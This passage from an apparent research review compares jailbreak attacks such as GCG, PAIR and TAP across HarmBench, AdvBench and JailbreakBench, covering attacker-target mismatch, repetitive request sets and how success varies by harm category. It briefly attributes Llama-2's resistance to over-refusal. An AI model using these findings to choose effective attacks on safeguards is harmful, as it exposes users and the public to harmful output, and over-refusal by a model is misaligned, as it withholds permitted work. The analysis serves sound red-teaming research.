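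Many comparisons pair an older attacker model with a newer target. Researchers often chose Vicuna-13B or Mixtral as the attacker because better-trained models tend to refuse the task. Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral, from 2023, against Llama models released up to a year later, and Beyer and colleagues used Vicuna-13B against Llama 3.1 8B. This mismatch doesn't affect GCG, which uses no attacker model, but the comparisons probably understate what PAIR could do with a current one.

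The mismatch can also favor the attacker model. Hofer and colleagues report that TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG. They measured success by checking what the agent did, which avoids the usual doubts about a judge. But TAP's attacker model was GPT-5, which is far more capable than the target, and Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's lower score to unstable optimization within their compute budget. Their result is good evidence of what an attacker with access to GPT-5 can do to a small model, but weaker evidence about gradient-based attacks.

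Four early Llama models, Llama-3-8B and the three sizes of Llama-2, don't fit the general trend. They resisted even much stronger attackers, while later Llama releases followed the trend. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues suspect that Llama-2 resisted because it refuses too many requests in general, and Llama-3-8B because of adversarial training. Most comparisons of PAIR and GCG, including those in the PAIR paper, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, used Llama-2-7B as the hard target. PAIR's very low scores on that model may be due more to an unusual model family than to a weakness of the attack.

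The same paper extends the curve to people by treating a human attacker as a model that scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, and forecasts that people will succeed less and less against future models. This assumes that MMLU-Pro scores capture what makes a person good at jailbreaking, but the exam doesn't measure skill at holding a long conversation, which the live testers relied on.

### Which requests the attacks try

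AdvBench, the oldest of the three common collections, is repetitive. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviors in it, and Meade and colleagues found 25 requests that mention a bomb. Repetition should help attacks that reuse a suffix across requests, such as a universal suffix or PRS with self-transfer, because a suffix that works on one bomb request will probably work on another. PAIR starts afresh on each request, so it gains nothing from the repetition.

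AdvBench requests also often ask for information that is easy to find. One of HarmBench's developers spent ten minutes with Google on each of 20 AdvBench requests and found answers to half. The same person found no answers to 20 HarmBench requests that come with a supporting document.

Those document-based requests change the comparison. The table averages the HarmBench results over the 19 open models that GCG attacked directly.

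| Requests | GCG | TAP | PAIR | Direct request | Models on which GCG beat PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.1% | 64.4% | 54.2% | 29.6% | 16 of 19 |
| With a document | 74.8% | 69.8% | 68.2% | 52.8% | 11 of 19 |

GCG's lead over PAIR falls from 15 points to 7, while its lead over TAP stays at 5. Models complied with more than half of these requests without any attack, so every attack had less room to raise compliance. On HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text, most attacks did no better than asking directly, so including those requests in an average shrinks the differences between attacks.

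JailbreakBench's ranking of PAIR and GCG on Vicuna depends on one of its three sources of requests. Chao and colleagues report success rates for each source, which convert to the counts below.

| Source of the requests | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (18) | 15 | 15 |
| HarmBench and its predecessor (27) | 21 | 22 |
| Written for JailbreakBench (55) | 44 | 32 |

GCG's 11-point lead comes entirely from the new requests. On the 45 older ones, PAIR is ahead by one, so a benchmark made only of those would have shown the two methods nearly tied. Chao and colleagues attribute such differences to the mix of subjects, since the new requests cover areas that older collections neglected, such as government decisions and professional advice.

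The subject of a request also affects how much compute an attack needs. When Ehghaghi and colleagues split the results of the template attack on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL by type of harm, reaching 50% success took about five times as much compute for harassment and bullying as for cybercrime. The model's extra safety training had increased the compute needed most for harassment, misinformation and general harm. By their efficiency measure, it also made the model easier to exploit for cybercrime and illegal activities. The paper's text also lists chemical and biological weapons here, but a figure caption lists misinformation instead. Ehghaghi and colleagues think uneven training data is the cause, and cite a finding that some kinds of harm get more than three times as much coverage as others.

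The easiest category of request to jailbreak differs between models. In HarmBench, misinformation was the easiest category on Llama-2 and the GPT models, while chemical and biological weapons or drugs were easiest on Baichuan 2 and Starling. Ehghaghi and colleagues published this breakdown only for templates, so it is unknown whether GCG or PAIR would do better than other attacks in some categories and worse in others. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that GCG worked significantly better on coding prompts than on ordinary safety prompts, which makes such a pattern plausible.

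### The strongest models of late 2026

None of the comparisons cited here covers the strongest models of late 2026. The closest are the tests on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which used only black-box attacks. The largest model on which researchers directly ran both GCG and an attacker model was Llama-2-70B, from 2023. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in such tests had at most a few tens of billions of parameters.

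Extrapolating from these older models is risky because some trends hurt GCG and others hurt attacker models. Each GCG step takes more compute on a larger model, and the number of steps may grow too. Attacker models become less effective as targets improve, unless the attackers improve as fast. A developer could compare GCG and PAIR on its own closed model. Outsiders would have to use the largest recent models with downloadable weights.
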